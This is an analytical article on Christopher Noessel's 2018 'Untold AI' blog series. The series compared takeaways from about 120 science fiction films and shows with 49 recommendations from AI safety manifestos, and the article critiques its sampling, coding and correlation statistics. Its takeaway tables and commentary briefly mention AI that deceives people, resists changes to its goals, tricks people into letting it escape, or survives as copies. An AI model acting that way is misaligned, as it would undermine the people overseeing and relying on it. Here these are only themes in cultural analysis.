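# Chris Noessel's "Untold AI": comparing science fiction about AI with the concerns of AI researchers

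## The question and the films and shows examined

*Untold AI* is a study of how science fiction films and television shows treat artificial intelligence (AI). The interaction designer Christopher Noessel published it as a series of blog posts between April and July 2018. He identified the things that about 120 films and shows imply people should do about AI, and compared them with 49 recommendations from AI researchers and institutions. He found that 27 of the recommendations had no counterpart on screen.

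When Noessel wrote the series, he was working on AI products at IBM and had spent more than 25 years as an interaction designer, working out how people will operate products. He had also co-written a book on what designers can learn from the interfaces in science fiction, and he ran scifiinterfaces.com, a blog on the same subject.

### The workshop and the premise

The study began at a retreat in Norway in autumn 2017. The organiser, Andy Budd, wrote in *Norwegian A.I. Retreat* (2017) that the aim was to give a group of tired friends and colleagues a three-day rest. Budd chose AI as the theme largely because the venue, the Juvet hotel, had been a location for the film *Ex Machina*. Twenty designers, researchers and writers came, according to Big Medium's *The Juvet Agenda*, a participant's introduction to the list of questions about AI that the group wrote together.

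Anyone at the retreat could propose a session, and Noessel proposed one called "AI Narratives". Its question became the title of his first post, *What AI Stories Aren't We Telling (That We Should Be)?* (2018). Eight people, including Noessel, listed every AI they could think of from science fiction films and shows on red sticky notes, then grouped the notes by theme. Noessel also started a set of yellow notes with warnings from the AI community, but the group ran out of time before comparing the two sets, even after doubling the length of the session. He did the comparison himself on nights and weekends over the following months.

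Noessel asked the question because he believed that science fiction informally sets what the public expects of technology, and of AI in particular, and that those expectations affect attitudes, conversations, behavior at work and votes. He reasoned that if films kept telling misleading stories, somebody should ask film-makers for different ones. He wanted film-makers to take seriously the influence he thought they already had, not to make propaganda. In *Untold AI video*, the notice for a conference talk about the study, Noessel (2020) put the premise more strongly, saying that most people "know" AI through science fiction. He cited no audience research in either place. This matters because without the premise, a mismatch between the films and researchers' concerns would be interesting but would not need fixing.

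Noessel planned six steps. He would define his terms, list the films and shows, and work out the "takeaways" of each one, meaning what it implies about AI for its audience. He would then collect "imperatives", or recommendations, from "manifestos", his term for any document or book in which AI researchers or institutions say what people should do about AI. Finally, he would match takeaways with imperatives and list what had no match.

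### Narrow, general and super AI

The terms he defined first were three classes of AI.

- **Narrow AI** works in one domain and cannot carry what it has learned into another. Noessel's real examples are the Roomba vacuum cleaner, the Nest thermostat and self-driving cars. His fictional ones include Karen, the AI assistant in *Spider-Man: Homecoming*, and the ZF-1, a weapon in *The Fifth Element*.
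- **General AI** thinks roughly as a person does and adapts readily to new domains. HAL in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, the replicants in *Blade Runner* and the *Star Wars* robots C-3PO and BB-8 belong here.
- **Super AI** is orders of magnitude smarter than general AI, and so than people. Noessel names Deep Thought from *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*, the ruling AI of *The Matrix* and the title character of *Colossus: The Forbin Project*, but he doubts that any of them fully qualifies, since human characters keep outthinking them.

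Noessel separated the three classes because he thought each needed a different response, and therefore different stories. In his view, narrow AI has no motives of its own and gets safer as it gets more intelligent, although people can misuse it. General AI gets more dangerous as it gets more intelligent, partly because it comes closer to superintelligence. Super AI could wipe people out as a side effect of pursuing a badly chosen goal, or it could help with problems such as climate change, war and disease. He acknowledged that three classes might be too few to cover future AI, and used them as working categories.

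### How Noessel chose the titles

Noessel calls his sample the "survey". He started with the workshop's notes, added titles from a Wikipedia list, and then added a few that the film database IMDb tags with the keyword AI. He declined to write a formal definition of AI and relied on loose, everyday ones. In an interview that the science fiction fan site File 770 excerpted in August 2018, he said he had probably found most, though not all, of the relevant titles. He left out novels because his expertise was in screen science fiction, and he gave the same reason for leaving out video games when a reader of the blog suggested one.

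One of his rules for narrowing what remained excluded "mundane" technology, meaning devices that are clever, useful and nearly free of risk. His example was the automatic doors in *Star Trek*, which seem to judge whether a person means to walk through. That is harder than it looks, but nobody needs a policy on the doors. He did not mean to exclude all everyday AI, and said he would like to see useful narrow AI in fiction, such as IBM's Watson for Oncology, a system for helping doctors with cancer cases. He disclosed that he had worked at IBM for a year and a half.

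Noessel also excluded comedies, because a viewer cannot easily tell which parts of a joke belong to the fictional world. He left out the female robots of the *Austin Powers* films for this reason. But he did not apply the rule consistently. His list includes *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy* and an episode of the cartoon *Rick & Morty*, and in *Untold AI*'s post on "pure fiction" he describes two of the surveyed shows as comedies.

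Each story counts once, however many AIs it contains. *Avengers: Age of Ultron*, for example, is a single entry even though it has at least four (Ultron, JARVIS, Friday and Vision). Noessel argues persuasively for considering a story's AIs together. A film with only evil AIs implies that people should avoid the technology, and a film with only good ones implies that they should build it quickly. A film with both might imply that people should avoid whatever made the evil one evil, which wouldn't be clear from looking at a single character.

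The rule works less well for television. Noessel gave a long-running series one line and judged it by its best-known AI, using the Daleks for *Dr. Who* and the android Data for *Star Trek: The Next Generation*. He admitted this was a cheat, since the message of such a series may change over the decades. He gave *Black Mirror*, an anthology of separate stories, a line for each of eight episodes, so it has eight times the weight of *The Next Generation* in every count that follows.

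Noessel weighted all stories equally, according to *Untold AI*'s post on takeaways, so the little-known *Infinity Chamber* counts as much as *Star Wars*. He did this even though he wrote that popular titles matter more than obscure ones, because he was looking for effects on society and more people see them. He considered weighting by time on screen but decided it was too much work for a hobbyist's blog. The counts therefore give a fair picture of what writers have produced, but a much rougher one of what the public has absorbed, which is what the premise is about.

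### Size and skews of the sample

The list in the first post contains 119 titles. Two weeks later, in *Untold AI*'s post on geography, Noessel put the total at 120 after adding some shows that he had reviewed on the blog but overlooked. The missing title may be *Forbidden Planet* (1956), which he discusses elsewhere in the series but does not list. He gave no other total when he presented the *Untold AI* poster in July, so "about 120" is the safest figure.

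The survey runs from *Metropolis* (1927) to releases of 2017, and most of its titles are recent. Noessel found that the number of shows per year rose after 1970, dipped briefly before 1999 and climbed steeply from about 2011. It did not fall along with research funding in the "AI winters" of 1974–80 and 1987–93. He says that dropping everything before 1995 would remove two-thirds of the survey. He seems to have reversed the fraction, since about 37 of the 119 listed titles are that old, a little under a third.

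Five franchises account for 29 titles, about a quarter of the list. There are eight episodes of *Black Mirror*, six *Star Wars* films, five *Terminator* films, five *Transformers* films and five entries from the Marvel Cinematic Universe. Noessel called the *Terminator* series overweighted but did not correct for this, because he would have had to time how long each film spends on AI.

The sample is also overwhelmingly American, with 103 of the 120 shows having at least one production company based in the United States. India, which makes nearly three times as many films as the United States, contributed four, and Nigeria, also one of the largest producers, contributed none. Noessel took this to mean that these countries are less interested in AI as a subject, but the way he collected titles is at least as likely an explanation. He acknowledged that his survey and IMDb probably favor English-language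 work, though he suspected that perfect data would leave the rankings much the same. He seems right about the American lead, which is enormous, but the sample is a poor basis for conclusions about Indian or Nigerian cinema. Readers soon pointed out omissions from other countries, including a Polish and Soviet Estonian film about a pilot named Pirx and the Catalan film *Eva*.

His other national rankings are weaker still. Australia ranked as the country most "obsessed" with AI, measured by the share of its films that appear in the survey. Its five films in the survey were two *Matrix* sequels, two *Resident Evil* sequels and a *Power Rangers* film. All belong to international franchises, which suggests that the ranking reflects where production companies have their offices far more than what Australians like to tell stories about. Hungary had the highest average score on the Tomatometer (the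 percentage of critics' reviews that Rotten Tomatoes counts as positive), entirely because of *Blade Runner 2049*.

General AI is by far the most common type. In *Untold AI*'s post on tone, Noessel attributes this to the demands of writing, since a general AI is a human character with one or two differences, whereas a super AI ought to win every conflict, which leaves a writer without a plot. He thought he had probably undercounted narrow AI, which often sits in the background where a viewer can miss it. He told his interviewer that a proper search for it would have made the survey about ten times larger for little gain, since narrow AI already existed and posed less of a threat. *The Fifth Element* is not on the list, although one of his own examples comes from it.

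Robots predominate too, but Noessel gives two different figures for them. In the tone post, robots appear in roughly 84% of shows, "virtual" AIs (those without a mobile body) in 42%, and both in 16%. In the later post on pure fiction, the robot figure is about 74%. The 84% is almost certainly a slip, because every show in the survey has at least one of the two kinds of AI, so the two shares minus the overlap must total 100%. They do with the later figure (74 + 42 − 16 = 100), but the earlier one gives 110%. On the corrected figures, 58% of shows have only robots and 26% have only virtual AIs.

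### How positive the stories are

Noessel scored each title's attitude to AI from −2 (very negative) to 2 (very positive). The *Terminator* series starts at −2, because its AI is evil and nothing offsets it, and rises once a reprogrammed robot joins the heroes. *Transformers* gets 0 because its good machines balance its bad ones. *Star Trek: The Next Generation* gets 2 because of the android Data, although a malevolent android, Lore, occasionally appears. Noessel did all the scoring himself and called the measure deliberately crude.

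The average score over the whole survey is slightly below zero. Scores began very low with *Metropolis* and the German film *Der Herr der Welt*, rose sharply in the 1950s because of the robots in *The Day the Earth Stood Still*, *Forbidden Planet* and *The Invisible Boy*, and later settled near neutral. The early swings mean little, because few years before 1977 have more than one title, and a single film can set the score for its year. The trend line on Noessel's chart ends just above zero while the average ends just below it, and he could not explain why, so the data support little more than the conclusion that the final score is close to neutral.

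Noessel expected some negative lean, because an evil machine is very "cinegenic", a word he uses for what plays well on screen. Audiences can hate the machine without the film condemning any country or ideology. A low score may therefore reflect the need for a villain more than any considered fear of AI.

Noessel could not explain one result and asked readers for help. Shows with general AI and shows with super AI both averaged slightly negative, but shows with robots and shows with virtual AIs both averaged slightly positive. The overlap between the last two groups could explain this. Shows with both robots and virtual AIs count towards both averages but only once towards the total, so if those shows are on balance favorable to AI, they can raise both groups' averages above zero while the average for the whole survey stays below it.

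## How stories and research documents were coded and matched

### Tagging the shows

To compare films and shows with policy documents, Noessel turned both into short statements, starting with the films and shows. For each title he asked, "What does this show imply that we should do, right now, about AI?" If the answer was already on his list of takeaways, he tagged the show with it, and if not, he added it. For example, he took "AI will need help learning" from a *Rick & Morty* episode in which an AI needs a person to explain which methods are reasonable.

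In *Untold AI*'s post on takeaways, Noessel acknowledges that a story can be about something that happened once, and imply nothing about AI in general. Dennis Feltham Jones, who wrote the novel behind *Colossus: The Forbin Project*, might protest that only Colossus is a tyrant, not every super AI. Noessel set the author's intention aside because he was interested in what audiences conclude. He thought viewers could rightly take a story's AI as typical unless the story marks it as unusual, through a character's remark or the different behavior of other AIs. He therefore took *Demon Seed*, which has one evil computer, to imply that "AI will be evil", although he considers the idea dumb.

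Focusing on the audience makes sense if the worry is about public expectations, but Noessel did not ask any viewers what they had concluded, so the tags record one attentive viewer's guess at what others would infer. He appealed to New Criticism, a school of literary criticism that reads a text without regard to its author's intentions. This supports setting aside what a story's creators intended, but not relying on what viewers infer, since leading New Critics also warned against judging a text by its effect on readers.

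At the Norwegian workshop each sticky note could sit in only one cluster, so *Person of Interest*, once filed under "Multiple AIs will balance", could not count towards any other cluster. Noessel's later spreadsheet has a row for each show and a column for each takeaway, so a show can have several tags. He also dropped workshop clusters that suggested no course of action, such as "Used to be human".

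The takeaways he kept don't name a course of action either. Nearly all are predictions about what AI or people will do, although his question was about what people should do. He connected predictions to actions only later, when he matched takeaways with imperatives, and that left a lot of room for judgment.

Noessel listed the 35 takeaways both alphabetically and by frequency. They fall roughly into four groups by subject. The numbers in the table are ranks, with 1 for the takeaway that appears in the most shows.

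| Subject | Takeaways and their ranks |
|---|---|
| AI living and working with people | AI will be useful servants (1), be "special" citizens with particular jobs or accommodations (5), solve problems or do work humans cannot (8), need help learning (11), be regular citizens (12), want to become human (17), learn to value life (18); neutrality is AI's promise (29) |
| AI in conflict with people | AI will seek to subjugate us (3), deceive us (4), seek liberation (6), be evil (7), seek to eliminate humans (14), treat humans as immaterial (15), violently defend itself (16) |
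| AI that is hard to predict or control | AI will evolve quickly (9), spontaneously develop sentience or emotions (10), pursue goals by unreasonable means (23), resist changes to its goals (25), interpret instructions in surprising ways (26), be replicable and so amplify problems (27), be too human (30), be truly alien (34); multiple AIs will balance each other (24); super AI will influence people through money (31) |
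| What people do with AI, and what it does to them | Evil people will use AI for evil (2); whoever controls the drones has the power (13); AI will diminish us (19), enable "mind crimes" against virtual minds (20), make privacy impossible (22); copying minds will have unintended effects (21); we will use AI to replace people we have lost (28), copy ourselves as AI (32), pair with AI as hybrids (33); AI will not be able to fool us (35) |

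The ranking does not show how few titles contain many of the takeaways. *Untold AI*'s post on ratings lists all the shows with the tenth-ranked takeaway, spontaneous sentience, and there are only 12. Each of the 25 takeaways ranked below it therefore appears in at most a tenth of the surveyed titles. "AI will be too human", ranked 30th, appears in two comedies, so each of the last five takeaways appears in only one or two titles.

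Noessel also charted the top seven over time and found that none dominates as the number of shows grows. Useful servants peaked in the 1950s because of Robby the Robot. Deception rose most recently, and he suspects that low cost is part of the reason, since a line of dialogue can establish that an actor is playing a robot without special effects. To him, evil AI seemed to have run its course except in the *Terminator* films.

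Noessel tagged the shows alone, making about 4,200 yes-or-no decisions (120 shows times 35 takeaways). Researchers who code texts this way usually have a second person independently code at least a sample, then report how often the two agree. Noessel did neither, so we can't tell how many tags another careful viewer would have assigned differently. He openly called the takeaways "wholly debateable" and the work more a craft than a science, and he put the spreadsheet online. His list of takeaways also grew as he went. Shows he tagged early could get a later takeaway only if he went back to them, and he describes no second pass.

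### Which takeaways appear together

Noessel then looked for takeaways that tend to occur in the same shows by calculating a Pearson correlation coefficient for each pair. In *Untold AI*'s post on correlations, he warned that the sample was small and that he was at the limit of his statistical skills. He counted 630 combinations, but that total includes each of the 35 takeaways paired with itself. Excluding those leaves 595 pairs.

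For yes-or-no tags, the coefficient compares the number of shows that have both tags with the number that chance would predict. If *N* is the number of shows, *a* and *b* are the numbers with each tag, and *c* is the number with both, then

$$r = \frac{Nc - ab}{\sqrt{a(N-a)\,b(N-b)}}$$

The result lies between −1 and 1. It is positive if the tags appear together more often than expected by chance, zero if they appear together exactly as often, and negative if less often.

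The highest value, 57%, is for the pair "We will use AI to replace people we have lost" and "AI will not be able to fool us". Noessel's explanation is that a perfect replacement would leave a story without tension. He may be right, but the second takeaway is the rarest in the survey, and a single shared show is enough to produce the figure. The coefficient is 0.57 if one tag appears only in that show and the other appears in that show and two others.

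Two pairs tie for second place at 56%. One pairs "AI will make privacy impossible" with mind crimes, and the other pairs it with multiple AIs that balance each other. Noessel suspected that the first was almost entirely due to *Black Mirror* and that the second came from *Colossus* and *Person of Interest*. He was probably right to look for particular titles instead of a general pattern, because a few shows are enough to produce this figure. If one idea is tagged on three shows and the other on four, with two shows in common, the result is already 56%.

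He misread the other end of the scale. "Who controls the drones has the power" and "AI will seek to subjugate us" scored 0, and he concluded that they were the only two takeaways that never appeared together. But two tags that never appear in the same show have a negative coefficient. If one appears in 20 of 120 shows, the other in 10, and no show has both, the formula gives −200 divided by about 1,483, or roughly −0.13. A coefficient of exactly zero would require some overlap, so either these takeaways appear together in at least one show or their coefficient was not exactly zero.

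They are also very unlikely to be the only pair of takeaways without a shared show. "AI will be too human" appears in only two titles, which would have to include all 34 other takeaways between them for it to share a show with each one.

The three pairs just above zero have a similar problem. Noessel thought that solving problems for people and seeking to eliminate people were almost incompatible, because he believed only *Alphaville* did both. But two takeaways that appear in 12 and 10 of 120 shows would share one show on average by chance, so one shared film is no evidence that writers find the ideas hard to combine.

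Noessel used a better procedure a year later in Sci-fi Interfaces' *Gendered AI* (2019), a study of how fictional AIs present gender. He multiplied the shares of characters with each of two attributes to estimate how many should have both, then subtracted that estimate from the actual number. He correctly read a negative result as fewer than expected. He also ran chi-square tests, which check whether differences are larger than chance would readily produce. He said he changed methods because Pearson correlations suit continuous values, whereas his new variables were categories. But the takeaway tags were categories too, and Pearson's coefficient does work for yes-or-no data. The problems with the 2018 analysis were that he misread correlations of zero and did not test for chance. These mistakes do not affect the list of untold imperatives, because he did not use the correlations in the matching.

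### Turning manifestos into imperatives

For the research side, Noessel searched the web and books for documents by groups that think about the big picture of AI. His list on Sci-fi Interfaces has nine manifestos:

- the Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures (2008–2009), a study by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society
- the Asilomar AI Principles, a set of 23 principles that came out of a 2017 conference in California
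- a page on the benefits of AI by the Future of Life Institute, a think tank concerned with extreme risks from technology
- the same institute's open letter on AI, with its research priorities
- *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), a report on forecasting and preventing misuse
- the mission statement of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on making smarter-than-human AI beneficial
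- the tenets of the Partnership on AI, an industry-founded non-profit
- *Superintelligence* (2014), a book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom
- *Smarter Than Us* (2014), a short book by the researcher Stuart Armstrong

The selection leans heavily towards long-term risk. The Future of Life Institute organised the Asilomar conference and, according to its *AI FAQ* (2015), initiated the open letter, so it is behind three of the nine. MIRI, Bostrom and Armstrong are all mainly concerned with AI that surpasses people. Noessel included no government reports, although the institute's reading list contains two from the White House, along with Stanford's One Hundred Year Study on AI. An imperative's presence on his list therefore shows only that somebody in this circle urged it, not that AI researchers in general did.

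The list does, however, draw on prominent AI researchers. The AAAI panel included Barbara Grosz, Tom Mitchell and Andrew Ng, and its brief covered legal, ethical and economic questions as well as loss of human control. The brief also mentions popular films about machines escaping control as one source of public anxiety, so at least one manifesto was partly a response to the kind of story Noessel was comparing it with. The Partnership on AI adds a commercial view. *AI Partnership Launched by Amazon, Facebook, Google, IBM, and Microsoft* (Parloff, 2016) reported that these five companies founded it; one of them employed Noessel.

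Noessel searched the manifestos for recommendations. When he found one, he tagged the manifesto it came from, then checked the others for similar ones. He called the process "lossy compression" and said it was his own interpretation rather than scientific. He invited readers to suggest imperatives to merge or split.

Condensing the research documents into short statements could lose important detail. For example, under the second Asilomar principle, as reproduced by LegiScan, investments in AI should come with funding for research on ensuring its beneficial use. Noessel's list includes "We must fund AI research". If he based that item on the principle, he turned a call for research on safety, law and ethics into a call for AI research of any kind.

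Noessel sorted the imperatives by when they apply. General ones apply for as long as AI exists, short-term ones apply now, and long-term ones matter mostly once general AI exists. He credited the split between short and long term largely to Asilomar. The *Untold AI* post on the manifestos lists 48 entries, including the specific items under broader headings, but two weeks later he gave the total as 49.

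The 23 general entries range from technical demands (AI must be secure, explainable, controllable and free from bias) to advice for the field, such as avoiding hype and teaching legislators about AI. Among the 17 short-term entries are managing disrupted labor markets, sharing benefits fairly, banning autonomous weapons and writing liability law. The long-term group has only eight:

- ensuring human welfare
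- using AI on problems people cannot solve alone
- giving AI a human-like ability to learn
- making AI reliable
- managing its risks and rewards
- avoiding mind crimes
- preventing economic control of people
- building superintelligences that balance each other

In July 2018 Noessel added two manifestos, one of which was the set of AI principles Google had published the month before. The principles include seven objectives, such as avoiding unfair bias, being accountable to people and protecting privacy, and rule out four kinds of application, including weapons. This shifted the selection a little towards present-day concerns.

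The other was the Juvet Agenda, the questions that came out of the Norwegian retreat. *AI and the Juvet Agenda* (Follett, 2017) lists its four themes: who holds power over AI; how fair, open and authentic it is; what it does to the well-being of people and society; and what people can do about it. Noessel originally left it out to stay objective, because he was one of its main contributors. After he added it, he reported on Sci-fi Interfaces that it was the best-connected manifesto of all. This is unsurprising, since he had helped write it and had also chosen the takeaways and drawn the connections. It also fits awkwardly on the research side of the comparison, because Big Medium describes the group's purpose as stepping outside the engineering perspective.

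Adding the Agenda made Noessel realise that he needed a takeaway about AI enabling or requiring new models of governance, and he then found it in "a fair number of movies" already in the survey. He had missed the theme before, which suggests that a different set of manifestos would have led him to see different things in the same films.

### Matching the two lists

Before matching, Noessel gave four items a "pass", meaning he would not worry whether they had a counterpart. He passed two imperatives: "We must take care to only create beneficial intelligence", because fiction can usefully show the dangers, and the need for good AI design tools, because design work does not film well. He also passed the takeaways "AI will be useful servants", which he thought was already part of the manifestos' overall goals, and "AI will be replicable", which he thought was obvious.

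The passes had little effect. Two weeks later, Sci-fi Interfaces (2018) listed beneficial intelligence as seen in the survey and design tools as untold. *Untold AI*'s post on pure fiction lists replicable AI among the takeaways without a match.

He also dismissed takeaways that he considered myths, based on the Future of Life Institute's *The Top Myths About Advanced AI*. That page calls the fear of AI turning evil a red herring, because the real danger is a very competent system whose goals differ from ours. It also rejects worries about AI becoming conscious, because what matters to people is what a system does, not what it feels. Noessel did not say which takeaways he dismissed, but "AI will be evil" and spontaneous sentience are the obvious candidates.

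The page is a weak basis for dismissing the sentience takeaway, since it argues that consciousness is irrelevant to the risk, not that machines will never be conscious. Using it also meant that the institute behind a third of the original manifestos decided which stories were not worth comparing with them. If Noessel had included "AI will be evil" in the comparison, it might have been matched, since an evil machine has at least some relation to the imperative to prevent malicious AI.

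He then tagged each remaining takeaway with every imperative to which it was "related". For example, he linked "AI will seek to subjugate us" to the imperatives that AI must be valid, which he defines as not doing what people don't want it to do, and that the goals of general AI must be aligned with ours. Once he had linked all the takeaways, he set the spreadsheet to highlight everything without a link. The highlighted takeaways became the pure fiction list, and the highlighted imperatives became the untold list.

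The rule can be generous. A film about a machine tyrant counts as covering validity if it shows the problem that the imperative is meant to prevent, even if nobody in it tests a machine or discusses how to. The rule also ignores frequency, so a link to one takeaway from a single obscure show is enough to remove an imperative from the untold list.

Noessel did not apply this generous standard consistently. He found the takeaway "Multiple AIs balance each other" in *Colossus*, *Person of Interest* and *Avengers: Age of Ultron*, yet he listed the imperative to research and build superintelligences that balance each other as untold. He may have linked the takeaway instead to the imperative against intelligence monopolies, which he counts as seen. He may also have reasoned that no show depicts people deliberately building such a balance, but by that standard a story about a tyrant would not cover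 validity.

Security is a similar case. Noessel lists "AI must be secure" as untold, and he explains it as keeping AI away from wrongdoers. Yet evil people using AI for evil is the second most common takeaway in his survey. If a story only has to show the problem, both imperatives should come off the untold list. If it has to show the remedy, many of the imperatives he counted as seen should be added to that list.

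## Which concerns fiction tells and which it leaves untold

In June 2018, Noessel compared his two lists and found that 22 imperatives had a counterpart in the survey and 27 did not. In the poster he published the following month, he put the number of untold imperatives at 29.

The lists he printed in June give slightly different figures. They contain 22 seen imperatives and 25 untold ones, leaving aside "We must create effective public policy", which is on both lists as a heading for specific laws. Counting that heading on both lists gives his total of 49, but splits it into 23 and 26. Moving one imperative from seen to untold would then give his figures of 22 and 27. The obvious candidate is "We must develop inductive goals and models", which concerns AI that infers causes from a few facts. He lists it as seen, but in the discussion below the list he says films don't show it.

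The rise to 29 is harder to explain. It came after he added Google's AI principles and the Juvet Agenda, but the only new imperative that Sci-fi Interfaces names, about new models of governance, had a matching takeaway and so should not have joined the untold list. On any of these counts, slightly more than half of the imperatives are untold, so the main result doesn't change.

Noessel sorted the imperatives into five groups. For each group, he suggested why films and shows leave out some of its imperatives. He also offered writers 19 story ideas in all. The table counts the imperatives as he printed them, excluding the public policy heading.

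| Group | Seen | Untold |
|---|---|---|
| Build the right AI | 11 | 7 |
| Build the AI right | 2 | 7 |
| Manage the risks | 8 | 6 |
| Monitor AIs | 1 | 1 |
| Encourage an accurate cultural narrative | 0 | 4 |

### What each group covers and omits

"The right AI" is about the system itself. Fiction covers most of the broad aims here, such as aligning an AI's goals with people's, keeping it controllable and having it work in teams with people, but it omits more specific properties. By Noessel's account, no show in the survey has an AI that states how confident it is, explains its reasoning, or makes decisions that a person can appeal to a human reviewer. He attributes this to films rarely giving a reason for an AI's character. BB-8 is good because somebody programmed it that way, and many villains are bad for no reason or for a human one such as revenge. One of his story ideas takes up the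 missing theme of accountability. In it, a jurist inherits cases from an AI judge, then discovers that the judge was secretly convicted of a crime against her.

Noessel also lists reliability as untold, on the grounds that all the AI on screen is reliable. That is too strong. In *2001*, HAL predicts that a part will fail, but the crew can find nothing wrong with it, and the plot depends on whether HAL has made a mistake.

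"Building the AI right" is about the process of development, which fiction covers much less. Noessel found only two of the nine imperatives in the fiction he surveyed: studying the psychology of how people react to AI, and borrowing safeguards from fields that already handle technologies with both peaceful and harmful uses. The missing imperatives include research funding, cooperation between researchers, good design tools, a broad debate on machine ethics and involving a wider range of people. Noessel thinks the reason is that development is hard to film. It is slow and repetitive, and the product often looks wrong until just before the end, so films reduce it to a montage. The closest example he found is the series *Person of Interest*, which shows the development of a surveillance AI in flashbacks.

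He suggested that television might have room for such stories, or that a film could show bad practices leading to bad AI. In one of his ideas, a boy adopts a "baby" AI at his bar mitzvah and must raise it to be a virtuous companion, and in doing so raises himself. The difficulty is probably smaller than he suggests. *The Social Network* was a hit about people building a website, and it worked because the drama came from their quarrels rather than from the coding.

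In the group on risks, the survey includes stories about malicious AI, autonomous weapons, privacy, mind crimes and the concentration of intelligence in a few hands. It lacks stories about methods for evaluating risk, disrupted labor markets, a fair distribution of benefits, and three areas of law (liability, humanitarian law and criminal justice). Noessel's explanation is partly the same as for the right AI. A bad machine implies that somebody failed to manage a risk, but the film seldom shows how. He adds that good risk management prevents the events that make a plot. His most direct attempt at a solution is a story about five colony ships, each with an AI that has evolved differently. Four are lost because each neglected one risk, and the slowest and most cautious ship survives.

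At least one of these omissions is doubtful. *Psycho-Pass: The Movie* is in the survey, and Noessel describes its plot as the discovery that someone has reprogrammed a crime-suppression AI to spare members of a corrupt government. If a story about a tyrannical machine counts as one about alignment, this should probably count as one about fair criminal justice.

Monitoring has only two imperatives. Noessel counted watching for malicious AI as seen in science fiction, and finding new ways to measure an AI's capabilities and effects as untold. He first wrote that he had "no idea" why the second was missing, since police and courtroom dramas are proven formulas that could easily accommodate it. Later in the same post he blamed exposition, because a writer has to explain both the AI and the system that watches it. This seems manageable in his own story idea, in which a technology-hating detective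 investigates misbehaving AIs and the detective's best-paying client turns out to be one. *Blade Runner* also suggests that it is manageable, since its detective uses a test to tell replicants from people, although the test doesn't measure how dangerous they are.

The four imperatives in the last group are to avoid hype, teach the public and legislators about AI, and bring researchers and legislators together. Noessel worried that a misleading picture of AI could make people complacent, or so frightened that they would try to stop its development. He found none of the four on screen, and explained that they concern how to tell stories, not what to tell them about. If so, they don't belong in a list of missing stories. Nor do some items in other groups, such as funding research, which are advice to institutions that no film could be expected to give. But Noessel also showed that public opinion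 about AI can be a subject for fiction. In one of his story ideas, a politician wins office by vilifying AI and ends public funding for it, and secret corporate and military systems then grow unchecked until they take over.

### Why Noessel thinks the gaps exist

Noessel explains the gaps in fiction about development and monitoring by saying the material isn't cinegenic (suited to film). There are many stories about the right AI and the management of risk, but they contain few accurate details, which he blames on a lack of knowledge about AI.

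The second explanation involves both audiences and producers. Audiences understand AI only vaguely, so a computer that wakes up when champagne spills on its keyboard, as in *Electric Dreams*, may seem as plausible to them as an AI that tricks people into letting it escape. Producers choose scripts they expect to succeed, and even those who know better have little reason to reject an implausible one. Audiences get much of their knowledge from producers' films, so their understanding stays vague. Noessel thought the best way to break this cycle was to educate audiences, who would then put pressure on producers.

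He gave no evidence that better-informed audiences would reject such films, and there is some reason to doubt that they would. Plenty of people know that sound doesn't travel through space and still enjoy the explosions in *Star Wars*. The demands of drama probably shape these films more than the audience's knowledge does. Hermann (2021), in *Artificial intelligence in fiction*, argues that science fiction is drama for a human audience, not a way of assessing technology, and that AI characters are often human-like or autonomous because the drama needs them to be. On this view, an accurate detail gets into a film when it helps the plot, however much the audience knows.

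Noessel later wrote in *Evaluating strong AI interfaces in sci-fi* that writers can hardly be expected to put a blueprint for general AI in a script, since computer scientists themselves aren't certain how to build it. He still thought that skipping over an AI's creation carried risks.

### The "pure fiction" takeaways

The comparison also produced a list of takeaways from science fiction that match nothing in the manifestos. In the *Untold AI* post on these, Noessel says there are 12 but lists 11. The missing one may be "AI will be useful servants". He had exempted it from matching along with "AI will be replicable", which is on the list. He gives four reasons why researchers might not be interested in these takeaways, which he calls educated guesses, and invites the manifestos' writers to correct him.

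Two of Noessel's takeaways are about AI as citizens. In some shows, such as *Buck Rogers in the 25th Century*, society treats AIs much like anybody else. In others, such as the recent *Westworld* series, they are a separate class, often of servants. Noessel thought these stories raised good moral questions, but that general AI was a long way off and nobody would need practical answers until it was close.

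He also wrote that the questions were "somewhat entailed" in calls for a robust ethics of AI. This fits poorly with his results, because the need for a broad dialogue on machine ethics is one of his untold imperatives. If he had linked the two, both citizenship takeaways would have left the pure fiction list and the imperative would have left the untold list. The omission matters because "special" citizens are the fifth most common takeaway in the survey.

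**AI will mostly be what people program it to be.** Six takeaways fall under this heading, and Noessel objects to each for a somewhat different reason:

- *AI will be evil.* He thinks film-makers, especially between 1965 and 1985, used AI as a new costume for the same old villains. An AI that does turn out evil will have become so for some reason, and a story should show the reason so that people can avoid it.
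- *AI will spontaneously develop sentience or emotions.* He accepts that a designed process might lead to something like emotions, and praises *Ex Machina* for showing this. He objects to accidents such as the spilled champagne.
- *AI will learn to value life.* He considers this the worst of all, because it reassures people that an AI's original goals don't matter: machines will come to love humans by watching them, as in *Chappie*. He thinks developers have to build in good goals from the start.
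- *AI will want to become human.* An AI might have reason to pass as human, for example to deceive people or escape persecution, but he sees little reason for it to want to be one.
- *AI will be too human.* He thinks developers would fix this if it became a problem, and that researchers worry more about AI with too little regard for human welfare.
- *Copying human minds will have unintended effects.* He grants that copying could reproduce a mind's flaws, but says most computer scientists expect to reach general AI by other routes.

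**Two takeaways from the stories are really about people.** One is that humans will copy themselves as AI to escape illness and death, as in the *Black Mirror* episode "San Junipero". Noessel finds the ethics interesting but doesn't think it concerns scientists. The other is that AI will not be able to fool us, which he calls narcissism. People are fooled all the time with existing technology, and he thought a story suggesting otherwise would weaken the skepticism they were going to need.

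**Some things go without saying.** Noessel applied this only to the takeaway that AI can be copied, which amplifies any problem with it. He conceded that copies would make an escaped AI hard to destroy, but considered this secondary because copies of a beneficial AI would do no harm. His reasoning leaves out copies of a harmful AI, which are what worry people.

Noessel wanted film-makers to stop telling all these stories, or at least audiences to recognise them as fantasy. His reasons apply much better to some takeaways than to others. A story in which a spilled drink makes a computer sentient gives a false idea of how computers work. But the legal status of AI is an open question that the manifestos he used happened not to cover, and a story about it isn't misleading just because it has no match in them.

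### Ranking the shows

Noessel used the matches to choose the ten shows that best "stick to the science". He presented them as a mock awards ceremony, the Fritzes, named after Fritz Lang, the director of *Metropolis*. A show earned one point for each takeaway that matched an imperative and lost five for each "pointless and distracting myth". He then multiplied the total by the show's Tomatometer rating, to reward good storytelling as well. If *m* is the number of matched takeaways, *k* the number of myths and *T* the rating, then

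$$\text{score} = (m - 5k) \times T$$

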